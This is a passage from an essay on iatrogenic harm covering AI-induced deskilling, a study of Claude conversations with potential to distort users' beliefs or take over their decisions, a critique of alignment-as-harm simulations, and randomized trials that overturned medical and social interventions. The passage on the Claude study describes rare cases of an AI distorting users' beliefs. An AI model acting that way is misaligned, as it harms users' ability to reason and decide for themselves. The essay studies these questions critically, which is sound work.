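Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times their odds in the first, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, compared with an estimate of 0.69 in the Polish study. The two studies used different measures, but a lasting loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely among these doctors, though a small one remains possible. The evidence on the inexperienced doctors is weaker, because their last phase came about 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss, and three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in that last phase.

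The results may not conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues think the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. In that case, "deskilling" is partly the wrong word, since a doctor who has come to expect help can look less carefully without losing the skill.

Other studies are more reassuring but also have weaknesses. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, describes three years of data from a single center showing no decline in performance on examinations without AI, although the research team included the system's developers. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that training with AI improved trainees' later colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors. Sánchez concludes that the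 evidence does not establish how large or lasting any harm from reliance on AI is, which seems right.

### Students who practice with AI

Unlike the Polish doctors, who may have lost a skill they already had, students who rely on AI may never acquire the skill in the first place. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment on this with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. They described it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025. The experiment ran over four 90-minute mathematics sessions in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

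Some students practiced with only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT-4, either through a standard chat interface ("GPT Base") or with prompts designed to protect learning ("GPT Tutor"). The researchers randomly assigned whole classrooms, as Christensen and Donohue (2024) mention in their simulation of the trial, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The experiment therefore had about fifty independent units rather than a thousand.

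Grades on the practice problems were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. When the students then worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had access, so a class that would have averaged 60 points would average about 50. GPT Tutor largely prevented this loss. According to Knowledge at Wharton, students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned. This makes the harm harder to correct, because students who feel they are learning have no reason to change their habits.

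This randomized trial is stronger evidence of cause than the Polish study. But it covers one school, one subject, a few weeks' material and a model that is now old, and it cannot show whether the students caught up later. The OECD warned in 2026 that AI may limit long-term learning. That warning is only partly independent support because it used the same experiment as an illustration, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning*.

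With GPT Tutor, different prompts for the same model removed most of the social harm. This is hard to reconcile with Illich's view that only political action against the dominance of the professions could reverse such harm.

### When a lost skill matters

Losing a skill does little damage if nobody needs it again. For example, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) does not count people as disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS.

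A rough calculation tests this argument for colonoscopy. In one trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Suppose that regular use of AI also cut the unaided rate by the 6 percentage points seen in Poland, to 34.4%. Doctors would still find adenomas in more patients than before if they used AI in at least 30% of examinations, since 0.3 × 54.8 + 0.7 × 34.4 is about 40.5. This assumes that the trial measured AI's benefit accurately, which Budzyń and colleagues give a reason to doubt.

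It also assumes that doctors need their own skill only when the AI system is off, but they need it to catch the system's mistakes too. A doctor who can't find adenomas herself is unlikely to notice one that the system has missed. Errors can also be correlated across hospitals. If an update worsens a model that many hospitals depend on, all their doctors will need the skill in the same week.

Illich would have objected even to a tool that never failed, because he valued people's ability to cope without professionals for its own sake. Whether he was right is a question of values that experiments cannot settle.

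A radical monopoly can also develop without anyone losing a skill. Suppose a company stops labeling its files because its AI agent can search their contents. If the agent stops working, even an employee with excellent filing skills can't find a contract. Tests of individual skill would not reveal this dependence. To detect it, researchers would have to check whether the alternatives to AI still exist.

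### Judgment handed over to AI

Cultural harm is the hardest of Illich's levels to test. The AI equivalent would be people no longer working out for themselves, or with friends and family, how to handle a quarrel, a bereavement or a moral choice. To show this, researchers would have to follow people for years, compare heavy users of AI with similar people who seldom use it, and find that the heavy users had become less able to reach decisions they could stand by. Illich's theory is also hard to refute. People who have lost their old ways of coping may not miss them, so his supporters can count both distress and contentment as evidence for it.

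Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, have come closest to measuring the handover of judgment. They compare it with a visit to a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and shapes what the patient believes about his own health. This creates a potential for disempowerment, whether or not the doctor misuses this power. They looked for the same potential in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, and used other Claude models to classify them. A conversation counted if it could distort the user's beliefs, or if the user delegated moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. Some users, for example, asked for complete romantic messages and seem to have sent them word for word.

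Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Signs that the user's beliefs had actually become distorted appeared in 0.048%, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

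Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. But classification errors could also make the figures too high. On a test set, the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, though the scale has only four levels. Because these events are so rare, wrongly flagging just one harmless conversation in 2,000 would account for about two-thirds of the severe cases of potential belief distortion.

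The study also has no comparison group of people who did not use AI, and it looks at conversations one at a time, so it cannot show that anyone's judgment weakened. Moderate and severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Illich might have expected that of a dependent public, but we would also expect it if the advice was useful.

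Sharma and colleagues detected no cases in which a user's value judgments had actually become distorted, the category closest to Illich's cultural harm. There may have been none, or the affected users may not have noticed the distortion.

### Alignment training as the treatment

In all of these examples AI is the healer, but in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026), a forensic psychiatrist, makes it the patient. The treatment is alignment, meaning the training methods and safety instructions that make a language model behave according to its designers' values. Fukui applies Illich's three levels to simulations in which groups of AI agents, built on four commercial models, interacted under different filters and instructions.

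| Level | What Fukui measured | How he interprets it |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinical** | A hidden filter blocked content more often than an identical visible one | Censorship disturbs the group, which then produces more content to censor |
| **Social** | Agents analyzed ethical problems in private monologues but did not act on the analysis | Alignment has taken the place of the models' own ethical judgment |
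| **Cultural** | More complex safety constraints went with higher scores on an index of outward compliance and inner conflict | Ethical ideas outside the alignment framework have become unthinkable |

The interpretations go well beyond the measurements. Fukui varied the filters and instructions around models that developers had already trained, so his results provide little evidence of what training did to them. To measure that effect, he would have to compare the same models before and after alignment training.

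The index also has a simpler explanation: under the heaviest constraints, the instructions required each agent to check everything it wrote against a list of principles. Such an agent will naturally write about conflicts between the principles and what it planned to say. Fukui classifies monologues that combine compliance with conflict as "anguished self-reflection", but such text is not good evidence of anguish or of a lost capacity to act. Against the cultural claim, current models can readily explain and argue for ethical theories that conflict with their developers' rules, which they could hardly do if those theories had become unthinkable.

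Fukui also claims that the harm is inherent in alignment rather than a side effect of it. Illich accepted that medicine below his threshold injured people only through error or accident. To support Fukui's stronger claim, researchers would have to try many ways of aligning a model, including very light ones, and find damage every time. To show that alignment does more harm than good, they would also have to count the harm it prevents.

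## Randomized trials that overturned accepted medical treatments

Illich could not show that medicine killed more people than it saved, because he had no comparison group. Researchers have had comparison groups for some individual treatments, and in a few cases they found that a treatment doctors trusted was raising the death rate.

Doctors had come to trust these treatments largely through mechanistic reasoning, which means inferring from a theory of how the body works that a treatment helps. For example, bacteria cause many cases of pneumonia and antibiotics kill bacteria, so antibiotics should cure those cases. This kind of reasoning fails if any step is false, and it can fail even when every step is true, because the treatment may have some other effect that the reasoning leaves out.

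### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Survivors of a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) cites research that linked more than ten extra beats an hour to a fourfold higher death rate. The extra beats predicted death independently of how well the heart pumped, which suggested that they were more than a sign of a badly damaged heart. Several drugs suppressed the beats, so they seemed likely to prevent sudden deaths. According to the description of the trial's pilot study in CDEK, a database of drug research, the potential for saving lives was "tremendous".

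The number of extra beats on a portable heart recorder thus became a surrogate outcome for survival. A systematic review in 1983 found no evidence that the drugs reduced death rates, according to Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*. Two new ones, flecainide and encainide, still came onto the American market in 1986 and 1987. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved them for life-threatening arrhythmias and for milder ones that caused symptoms. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, writes that advertisements in medical journals minimized the drugs' known tendency to cause arrhythmias. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other by April 1989.

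The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the last step of the reasoning, that suppressing extra beats saves lives. Its patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Doctors first gave them flecainide, encainide or moricizine to see whether the drug suppressed the extra beats. By the end of March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 patients and suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%), according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). Only those 1,727 went on to the randomized comparison with a placebo. This selection favored the drugs because it excluded patients whose extra beats they had failed to suppress, so if suppression saves lives, the benefit should have appeared in this group.

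In April the trial's independent monitoring board was surprised to find in the interim results that 56 of 730 patients on flecainide or encainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped giving both drugs. The final count, after an average of ten months, was 63 deaths among 755 treated patients and 26 among 743 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991).

| Cause of death | Flecainide or encainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
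|---|---|---|
| **Arrhythmia** | 43 | 16 |
| **Other heart causes** | 17 | 5 |
| **Causes outside the heart** | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | 63 | 26 |

Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 (8.3%) died, compared with 26 of the 743 (3.5%) on placebo. The relative risk of death was about 2.4. The absolute increase was about 4.8 percentage points, or one extra death for about every 21 patients treated (1/0.048). This count of extra deaths is net of any patients the drugs saved.

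The extra beats may have been a marker of whatever kills these patients rather than a cause of death. That would explain why suppressing them did not save lives, but it would not explain why the death rate more than doubled. The drugs must also have done damage by some route that did not show up in the number of extra beats, and in 1991 the investigators still did not know what that route was. The number of extra beats was also a misleading guide to a drug's benefits. Maloney points out that beta blockers, another kind of heart drug, had improved survival after heart attacks, apparently for reasons unrelated to extra beats.

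Moricizine stayed in the trial because its interim results showed no significant excess of deaths. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that a second trial of the drug also ended early, because too many patients died of heart causes in their first two weeks on it and a long-term benefit looked unlikely.

### Estimates of the national death toll

*Testing Treatments* repeats an estimate that these drugs, at the peak of their use, caused tens of thousands of premature deaths a year in the United States, more than the number of Americans killed in action in the whole Vietnam War. The journalist Thomas Moore estimated that they caused more than 50,000 deaths over two years, as Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997) recount in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*.

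Estimates of those deaths come from multiplying an excess death rate by a number of users, not from a count. Applying CAST's excess of 4.8 percentage points to 200,000 users, for instance, gives about 9,700 extra deaths in ten months. But many of those users had never had a heart attack. The drugs had become extremely popular for fast rhythms that start above the ventricles, and CAST provides no estimate of the risk to those patients. *Preliminary report* describes the effect in other patients as unknown.

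Anderson and colleagues checked the claim against national statistics. The death rate from coronary disease fell steadily, from 126 per 100,000 in 1985 to 110 in 1988, when sales of the new drugs were near their peak, and 103 in 1990, after sales had collapsed. They calculated that an extra 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year would have been easy to see in these figures.

Their test is good evidence against a wave of deaths when the new drugs arrived, but much weaker evidence about antiarrhythmic drugs as a whole, which Moore's claim covered. Total sales of the broader class that includes flecainide and encainide fell slightly in those years, so the new drugs were mostly replacing older ones. If the older drugs were about as dangerous, the replacement would not have shown up in the national death rate. CAST established that flecainide and encainide killed patients like those in the trial, but the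 national death toll remains unknown.

### Steroids for head injury

A severe blow to the head can make the brain swell, which can be fatal. Corticosteroids reduce inflammation, so doctors gave them to head-injury patients for more than 30 years. A 1997 systematic review suggested that steroids cut the risk of death by 1 to 2%, but the studies it covered were too small to be conclusive.

The CRASH trial was meant to enroll 20,000 patients to settle whether corticosteroids reduce deaths after head injury. The researchers stopped at 10,008 after seeing the interim results. *Effect of intravenous corticosteroids on death within 14 days in 10008 adults* (2004) reports that 1,052 patients (21.1%) on steroids died within two weeks, compared with 893 (17.9%) on placebo, or one extra death for about every 31 patients treated. Edwards, Arango and colleagues (2005) reported in *Final results of MRC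 CRASH* that the gap remained at six months, when 25.7% of the steroid group and 22.3% of the placebo group had died.

Nobody knows why steroids failed to improve survival. They may not have reduced swelling in these patients, reducing swelling may not have saved them, or the drug may have harmed them in some unrelated way. The Bottom Line's *CRASH 1* lists as a limitation that the researchers did not investigate causes of death. The trial also enrolled only patients whose doctor was unsure whether to give steroids, so it provides no direct evidence about patients whose doctors felt certain. However, the extra risk did not differ detectably with the severity of the injury, which makes it less likely that some unidentified group of patients benefits.

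### Rapid fluids for children in shock

In shock, too little blood reaches the body's tissues. The standard treatment is a bolus, a large dose of fluid given quickly into a vein to restore circulation. International guidelines in 2008 recommended giving children up to 60 milliliters per kilogram of body weight, but graded the evidence as weak. Maitland, George and colleagues (2013), in *Exploring mechanisms of excess mortality with early fluid resuscitation*, traced the recommendation to two studies of 34 and 91 children at one hospital. Both studies included only children who had survived long enough to reach intensive care, so any child whom the fluids had killed sooner would have been missing from the data.

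The FEAST trial took place in Uganda, Kenya and Tanzania, in hospitals without mechanical ventilators. Researchers randomly assigned 3,141 children with severe fever and signs of poor circulation to a bolus (rapid infusion) of saline, a bolus of a solution of the blood protein albumin, or no bolus. All the children received antibiotics and a slow drip of fluid. Within 48 hours, 10.5% of the saline group, 10.6% of the albumin group and 7.3% of the group without a bolus had died, according to *Mortality after fluid bolus in African children with severe infection* (2011). The difference is about one extra death for every 31 children given a bolus.

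Unlike CRASH, FEAST shows fairly precisely where the reasoning behind the treatment failed. The boluses improved circulation, but this did not lead to better survival. An hour after treatment began, 43% of the children who received a bolus no longer had signs of shock, compared with 32% of the others. Yet deaths were higher with a bolus both among children whose shock had resolved and among those whose shock had not, though the difference among those whose shock had resolved could be due to chance.

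Maitland and colleagues expected to find that the extra fluid had built up in the children's lungs or made their brains swell. Instead, most of the excess deaths came from circulatory collapse, which boluses are supposed to prevent. They suggest that shock may partly be an adaptation that keeps a very sick child alive, and that reversing it quickly does damage. This explanation is also mechanistic reasoning, and nobody has tested it the way FEAST tested the reasoning behind boluses.

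Maitland and colleagues found the harm whether or not a child had malaria or anemia, contrary to some critics' argument that it was largely confined to children with one of these conditions. It is still unknown whether boluses do the same harm in hospitals with full intensive care. George and Maitland (2025), in *Fluid Resuscitation in Pediatric Cerebral Malaria*, note that since 2020 international guidelines have recommended against boluses where no intensive care is available, unless the child's blood pressure is low. Practice has changed less than the guidelines. Among Malawian children in research studies of malaria affecting the brain, the share who received a bolus fell only from 16.3% before the trial's publication to 12.1% after it.

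### Oxygen for premature infants

In the other three cases doctors could at least respond by stopping the treatment. With oxygen, stopping was also dangerous.

Most deaths of premature babies seemed to involve their breathing, so giving them oxygen was reasonable. New incubators in the 1940s could supply high concentrations for long periods, and more small babies survived. Doctors could not reliably monitor how much oxygen a baby was getting, and believed that oxygen did only good. *Retinopathy of Prematurity*, a history of the disease that followed, describes babies breathing more than 70% oxygen continuously for weeks, compared with 21% in ordinary air.

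Routine oxygen treatment damaged the growing blood vessels in premature babies' eyes. By 1953 the resulting disease, then called retrolental fibroplasia, had blinded about 10,000 children, according to Neonatology on the Web's *Retrolental Fibroplasia*, a history by the pediatrician William Silverman. A large American trial then compared routine oxygen with reduced oxygen in babies under 1,500 grams. Reduced oxygen halved the rate of the blinding disease, and death rates were about the same in the two groups (22% and 21%), according to *Oxygen diffusion kinetics, buffering capacity and phenotype*, a review of oxygen physiology.

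Doctors concluded from the trial that they could restrict oxygen safely, and for years they did so strictly, even for babies just born. The result was sound for the babies studied, but the trial had enrolled them only once they were two days old. It could not detect any deaths that restriction might cause on the first day, when babies with breathing trouble are in most danger.

In the 1970s the British physiologist Kenneth Cross examined death statistics for England and Wales and found that the long decline in first-day deaths had stalled when oxygen restriction began. He estimated that there were more than 700 excess deaths a year and about 50 fewer blind children, or some 16 deaths for each child whose sight was saved. Silverman quotes the estimate but adds that nobody can prove it, because much else in newborn care changed in those decades. *Further Observations on Cost of Preventing Retrolental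 Fibroplasia* (Bolton and Cross, 1974) reported that in New York the stall appeared only among low-birth-weight babies, as would be expected if restriction was responsible, since they were the ones receiving oxygen. This makes the explanation more likely, but the figure of 16 is still a rough guess.

Decades later, when doctors could measure oxygen in the blood continuously, five randomized trials measured the trade-off directly in extremely premature babies. They compared an oxygen target of 85–89% of the blood's full capacity with one of 91–95%. A project called NeOProM pooled their data on 4,965 babies. With the lower target, more babies died (19.9% against 17.1%) and more developed a dangerous bowel disease (9.2% against 6.9%), but fewer needed treatment for eye disease (10.9% against 14.9%). For every 1,000 babies, the lower target meant about 28 more deaths and 40 fewer babies treated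 for eye disease.

The groups did not differ significantly in death or major disability, the main outcome the researchers had chosen in advance. A doctor who read only that result might have concluded that the choice of target did not matter. The trials also compared ranges much closer together than those of the policies of the 1940s and 1950s, so NeOProM supports Cross's claim about the direction of the harm but not its size. *Oxygen saturation targets in neonatal care*, a recent review, still describes the best range as unknown.

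### Why doctors could not see the harm

If a doctor treated 100 people with head injuries in a year, about 18 would die without steroids and about 21 with them, going by the CRASH results. But chance alone commonly moves such a count up or down by about four, so even a doctor who kept careful records would not notice three extra deaths as unusual. A trial would need about 2,400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

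The doctor also never sees a comparison group of similar patients who did not get the treatment. Heart-attack survivors, unconscious accident victims and children in shock often die whatever treatment they get, so the illness or injury seems to explain each death. The pneumonia patient's reaction was easier to trace to the antibiotic, because a healthy throat would not have suddenly swollen shut on its own.

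This may be why the two harms from oxygen came to light so differently. This kind of blindness was new, and eye doctors noticed it within years, though they took about another decade to find the cause. Any deaths from too little oxygen were hidden among the many deaths that doctors already expected. When people correct only the harm they can see, they tend to push practice too far the other way.

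Doctors could see encouraging signs. The extra heartbeats disappeared from the recording, and the child's cold hands grew warm. A physician who trained shortly before CAST recalls in Sensible Medicine's *Most Important* that patients with dangerous arrhythmias tried one drug after another until one suppressed the arrhythmia in the laboratory. That routine rewarded doctors for finding a drug that improved the surrogate measure.

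There was also no conspicuous warning in either trial. In CAST, the two groups had similar numbers of fainting spells, new heart attacks and other nonfatal problems. *Mortality risk over time after early fluid resuscitation in African children* found no spike in deaths just after the bolus in FEAST. The risk of death fell more slowly over about four days in the children who had received a bolus, so a nurse would have seen a child improve and then, perhaps a day later, die of what looked like the original infection.

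Testing Treatments reports that companies, for commercial reasons, never published some trials suggesting that antiarrhythmic drugs were lethal. Doctors who prescribed the drugs in good faith were therefore ignorant of the danger partly because others had withheld evidence of it.

### In defense of mechanistic reasoning

These trials are famous because their results were shocking, so they cannot show how often established treatments fail. Mechanistic reasoning also suggested most of the treatments that work. Without it, researchers would have no way to choose which of the countless possible treatments are worth testing.

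The philosopher of medicine Jeremy Howick accepts mechanistic reasoning as evidence if the chain from treatment to outcome has no gaps and if the reasoner has allowed for the body's complexity, including the possibility that the treatment will backfire. Defibrillation, an electric shock that restores a normal heartbeat, comes close to meeting both conditions. A heart in ventricular fibrillation pumps no blood and the patient will die within minutes, so doctors can see each step happen and know what would have happened without the shock. The case for suppressing extra heartbeats had a gap, because nobody had shown that removing them prevented the fatal arrhythmia.

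Gaps in an argument are easier to see in hindsight. Someone reasoning about a drug can check the steps she has thought of, but she can't list every other effect the drug might have. Howick's conditions are therefore more useful for rejecting weak arguments than for justifying action on strong ones.

Rejecting mechanistic reasoning altogether would make trials less useful too. A trial's results apply directly only to people like those who took part, and deciding how far they extend to others requires some theory of why the treatment caused harm. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of the drug's current uses, argues that doctors applied CAST's findings to heart conditions the trial didn't study, and may now be withholding flecainide from patients it could help.

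### An AI system with a good theory and no comparison group

Suppose an AI system in 1988 had read everything published on heart rhythm and reasoned about it flawlessly. It might well have done better than many doctors by noticing that the 1983 review found no reduction in deaths and saying that the benefit was unproven. But it could not have worked out that the drugs more than doubled the death rate, because the literature did not contain the facts needed to infer this.

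An AI agent that acts on such reasoning is in the same position as the doctors. For example, an agent might maintain 1,500 pumps in a chain of factories. Pumps that vibrate in short bursts tend to fail, so the agent finds a motor setting that stops the bursts and applies it to every pump. The vibration readings improve at once. If the setting also strains the bearings, and the failure rates match the death rates in CAST, 125 pumps will fail over the next ten months instead of about 52. An agent with good records from earlier years would probably notice an increase that large. It could easily miss an increase as small as the one in CRASH, particularly if the pumps were getting older or the factories busier.

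The remedy is to leave the setting unchanged on half the pumps, chosen at random. This is much easier for the agent than it was for doctors, who needed years and hundreds of hospitals. Randomizing is harder when the agent's actions affect people, who may have a right to refuse to take part. A lecture on the website Neonatology on the Web criticizes the fact that a doctor may give a new drug to all his patients but needs permission to give it to a random half. A company could similarly find it simpler to let an agent change its advice to every customer than to test the change on a random half.

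Many copies of one model could together collect enough cases to detect harms that no single doctor could, but only if some copies act differently from others. Doctors disagreed about steroids, so some patients went without them and researchers had a reason to run a trial. If every copy recommends the same treatment, the only untreated people may be those who never consulted an AI system, and they are likely to differ from treated patients in age, income and health.

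## Controlled evaluations of social programs that harmed participants

People who run social programs rarely have a comparison group, so, like the doctors who gave steroids for head injuries, they usually can't tell whether they are helping or harming. Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician and professor of social ethics at Harvard, wanted to avoid this problem when he planned a program in the 1930s to keep boys out of trouble. His Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study was the first randomized experiment in criminology.

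### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

Cabot believed that a steady adult friend could steer a boy away from crime. Schools, churches, welfare agencies and the police in two cities near Boston referred nearly 2,000 boys. *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) describes how psychologists rated the 650 boys chosen on 142 characteristics, from physical health to discipline at home, and formed 325 pairs of similar boys. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair would get help. The study included "average" boys as well as "difficult" ones, so that taking part would not mark a boy as a future criminal.

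From 1939 to 1945 counselors visited the treated boys about twice a month, for five and a half years on average. They tutored the boys, took them on trips, advised their parents and arranged medical care. Between a quarter and a half of the boys also went to summer camp, depending on the account. The other boys received no special services.

Cabot died just before the program began. Later researchers followed the boys into old age.

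| Follow-up | Outcome | Treated | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1948** (325 pairs) | Boys who had appeared in court | 96 | 92 |
| | Offenses charged | 264 | 216 |
| **1956** (253 pairs) | Convicted of a serious crime | 107 | 95 |
| **1975–76** (253 pairs) | Had died | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| | Two or more crimes, among men with a criminal record | 78% | 67% |
| | White-collar or professional job, among men who answered | 29% | 43% |
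| **2016–18** (253 pairs) | Confirmed dead | 231 | 215 |

None of the differences in 1948 or 1956 was statistically significant. The criminologist Joan McCord expected a longer follow-up to show benefits. She and her assistants located 95% of the men, by then about 45, and searched court, hospital and death records. In *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (McCord, 1978), she reported that the program seemed to have had harmful side effects. According to Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts*, she told an interviewer that the result surprised her so much that she redid the analysis from scratch.

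Two-thirds of the treated men who returned a questionnaire said the program had helped them, and some credited their counselors with keeping them out of prison.

### How strong the evidence of harm is

McCord's son told Freakonomics Radio that the treated men did significantly worse on all seven of her main measures. *Deviancy training* (Gottfredson, 2010) shows that the 1978 results were more mixed. Equal numbers of treated and control men had been convicted of a crime, and equal numbers had died. The treated men who died were about six years younger at death on average, but each group had only about 24 deaths. Treated men reported more alcoholism and stress-related illness, yet about as many control men had received treatment for alcoholism (8%, against 7%). McCord also found no difference on many other outcomes, such as life satisfaction and political views, and comparing more outcomes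 makes it more likely that some will differ by chance.

A bigger problem dates from the Second World War, when gas rationing and a shortage of counselors forced the study to drop 72 of its pairs. The staff chose them partly by looking at how the treated boys were doing. According to Gottfredson, they dropped only boys with few needs and kept every "difficult" one. Dropping each boy's match from the control group did not fix this, because the match resembled him before the program began but might since have turned out much better or worse. The treated group therefore lost boys known to be doing well, while the control group lost a more ordinary mixture. In the published comparison of the remaining boys, the differences were small, but 19 of 20 favored the controls.

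The 1948 comparison of all 325 pairs avoids this problem and shows almost no difference in the number of boys who went to court. The experiment is therefore good evidence that years of friendly attention failed to reduce crime, but much weaker evidence that the attention did harm.

The latest follow-up, *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (2019), weakens the case for harm further. Welsh, Zane and colleagues compared deaths in the treatment and control groups 72 years after the program ended and found no statistically significant difference in the number of deaths, age at death, deaths before 40, or deaths from unnatural causes such as accidents and suicide. They conclude that the harm McCord found in middle age did not persist.

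But their results do not rule out harm. Every estimate was in the direction of worse outcomes for the treated men. At any given age, a treated man's risk of dying was an estimated 18% higher, with a confidence interval from 2% lower to 41% higher. By then nearly nine in ten of the men had died, so the number of deaths is also not very informative.

### Prison visits for teenagers

Scared Straight programs take teenagers into prisons, where inmates describe life inside, often shouting at them. The programs spread across the United States after a 1978 documentary about one at Rahway State Prison in New Jersey. The documentary claimed that nearly all the teenagers it filmed had stayed out of trouble.

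In *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs* (2013), Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues reviewed nine randomized or nearly randomized trials of programs that took young people to visit prisons. The trials covered almost 1,000 young people. In the seven trials whose results they could combine, the odds of a new offense were about 1.7 times as high for teenagers who had visited a prison as for those who had not (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.4). If 30% of teenagers would offend again without a visit, an odds ratio of 1.7 means about 42% would do so after one.

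This is stronger evidence of harm than the Cambridge study provides, because it comes from several experiments in different places. But the trials were small and are now decades old, and some departed from random assignment. In the Rahway evaluation, for instance, 41% of participants committed new offenses, compared with 11% of controls, but staff did not always follow the random assignment. The pooled result also cannot show why the visits backfired.

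### Debriefing after trauma

In a psychological debriefing session, held soon after a disaster, accident or assault, a counselor leads a person through what happened and how it felt, and explains what symptoms to expect. Debriefing was meant to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and by the 1990s many emergency services and employers offered it routinely.

A Cochrane review by Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002), *Psychological Debriefing for Preventing Post Traumatic Stress Disorder*, covered 15 trials of single-session debriefing. It found no reduction in PTSD or general distress, and recommended an end to compulsory debriefing. The evidence of harm comes mainly from the two trials with longer follow-ups. In a trial with burn patients, 26% of those debriefed had PTSD after 13 months, compared with 9% of those who were not. But the debriefed patients had, by chance, worse burns,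 which probably explains part of the gap.

The other trial followed people injured in traffic accidents. After three years, those who had been debriefed had more psychiatric symptoms, pain and anxiety as passengers than those who had not. The difference was clearest among people who had been badly distressed at the start, who tended to recover without debriefing but stay distressed with it. This trial was also small, and it had lost many of its patients by the three-year follow-up.

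Supporters of debriefing object that its inventor designed it for groups of emergency workers, as part of a longer program of support, and that most of these trials tested something else. This is a fair objection to applying the results to firefighters, but it doesn't justify the single sessions that many hospitals were offering to individual victims.

### Tennessee's pre-kindergarten program

Tennessee offers a year of free pre-kindergarten to four-year-olds from low-income families. Some schools had more applicants than places and admitted children by lottery. Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues used these lotteries to study 2,990 applicants in *Effects of a Statewide Pre-Kindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior through Sixth Grade* (2022). The same group had earlier followed about 1,000 of these children more closely in their first years at school.

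| Stage | Children offered a place, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| **End of pre-kindergarten** | Ahead in early reading, language and mathematics |
| **Start of kindergarten** | Teachers rated them better prepared |
| **End of kindergarten** | No longer ahead |
| **First grade** | Teachers rated their work skills lower |
| **Third grade** | Behind on state tests, most clearly in mathematics and science |
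| **Sixth grade** | Further behind in reading, mathematics and science |

By sixth grade the children offered a place also had more disciplinary offenses and poorer attendance, and received more special education. The later results are more reliable than the early ones because they come from state records on nearly everyone in the lottery. The early results cover only children whose parents agreed to the testing, and parents in the two groups agreed at different rates.

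The program would have looked successful if the evaluation had stopped after one year. Test scores may also understate a program's benefits. Gray-Lobe, Pathak and Walters used a similar lottery to study public preschool in Boston, and found that it had no detectable effect on test scores but raised the share of children who went to college straight after high school by about 8 percentage points. The Tennessee children might still catch up in ways that sixth-grade tests do not measure, though their disciplinary records give little reason to expect it.

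### Why the programs might have done harm

The best-known explanation is deviancy training, in which troubled young people reinforce one another's bad behavior. For example, one boy boasts about stealing, the others laugh, and he learns that stealing earns their approval. In *When Interventions Harm* (1999), Dishion, McCord and Poulin looked for signs of deviancy training in the Cambridge data. Boys who went to summer camp once did no worse than their matched controls, but boys who went more than once were more likely than their controls to have bad outcomes, by a ratio of ten to one. McCord later suggested that the camps gave the boys plenty of unstructured time together.

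However, the coin toss did not determine which boys went to camp. Counselors may have sent the boys who were already in the most trouble, and nobody recorded what the boys said to each other there. Welsh (2025), in *The Longitudinal‐Experimental Design and the Development and Prevention of Criminal Offending*, still counts the Cambridge results as support for deviancy training as a cause. That seems to overstate the evidence, given the possible selection bias.

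Dishion and colleagues had better evidence from a separate experiment, in which high-risk young teenagers who attended group sessions with their peers later smoked more and behaved worse at school. Gottfredson and her students observed deviancy training directly in after-school programs. Both deviancy training and violence were more common during less structured activities, and more adult supervision did not counteract the influence of peers.

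In *Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youths*, Weiss, Caron and colleagues (2005) reexamined the studies cited for the wider claim, analyzed a larger set of treatment trials, and concluded that researchers had overstated the danger of treating such young people in groups. Bringing disadvantaged teenagers together can also help them. *Impact of summer programmes on the outcomes of disadvantaged or ‘at risk’*, a systematic review, includes a study of a summer jobs program in New York City whose participants had an 18% lower death rate four years later. Deviancy training clearly happens, but researchers have not settled how often it outweighs a program's benefits. Deviancy training also cannot explain the debriefing results, since most of those patients met a counselor alone.

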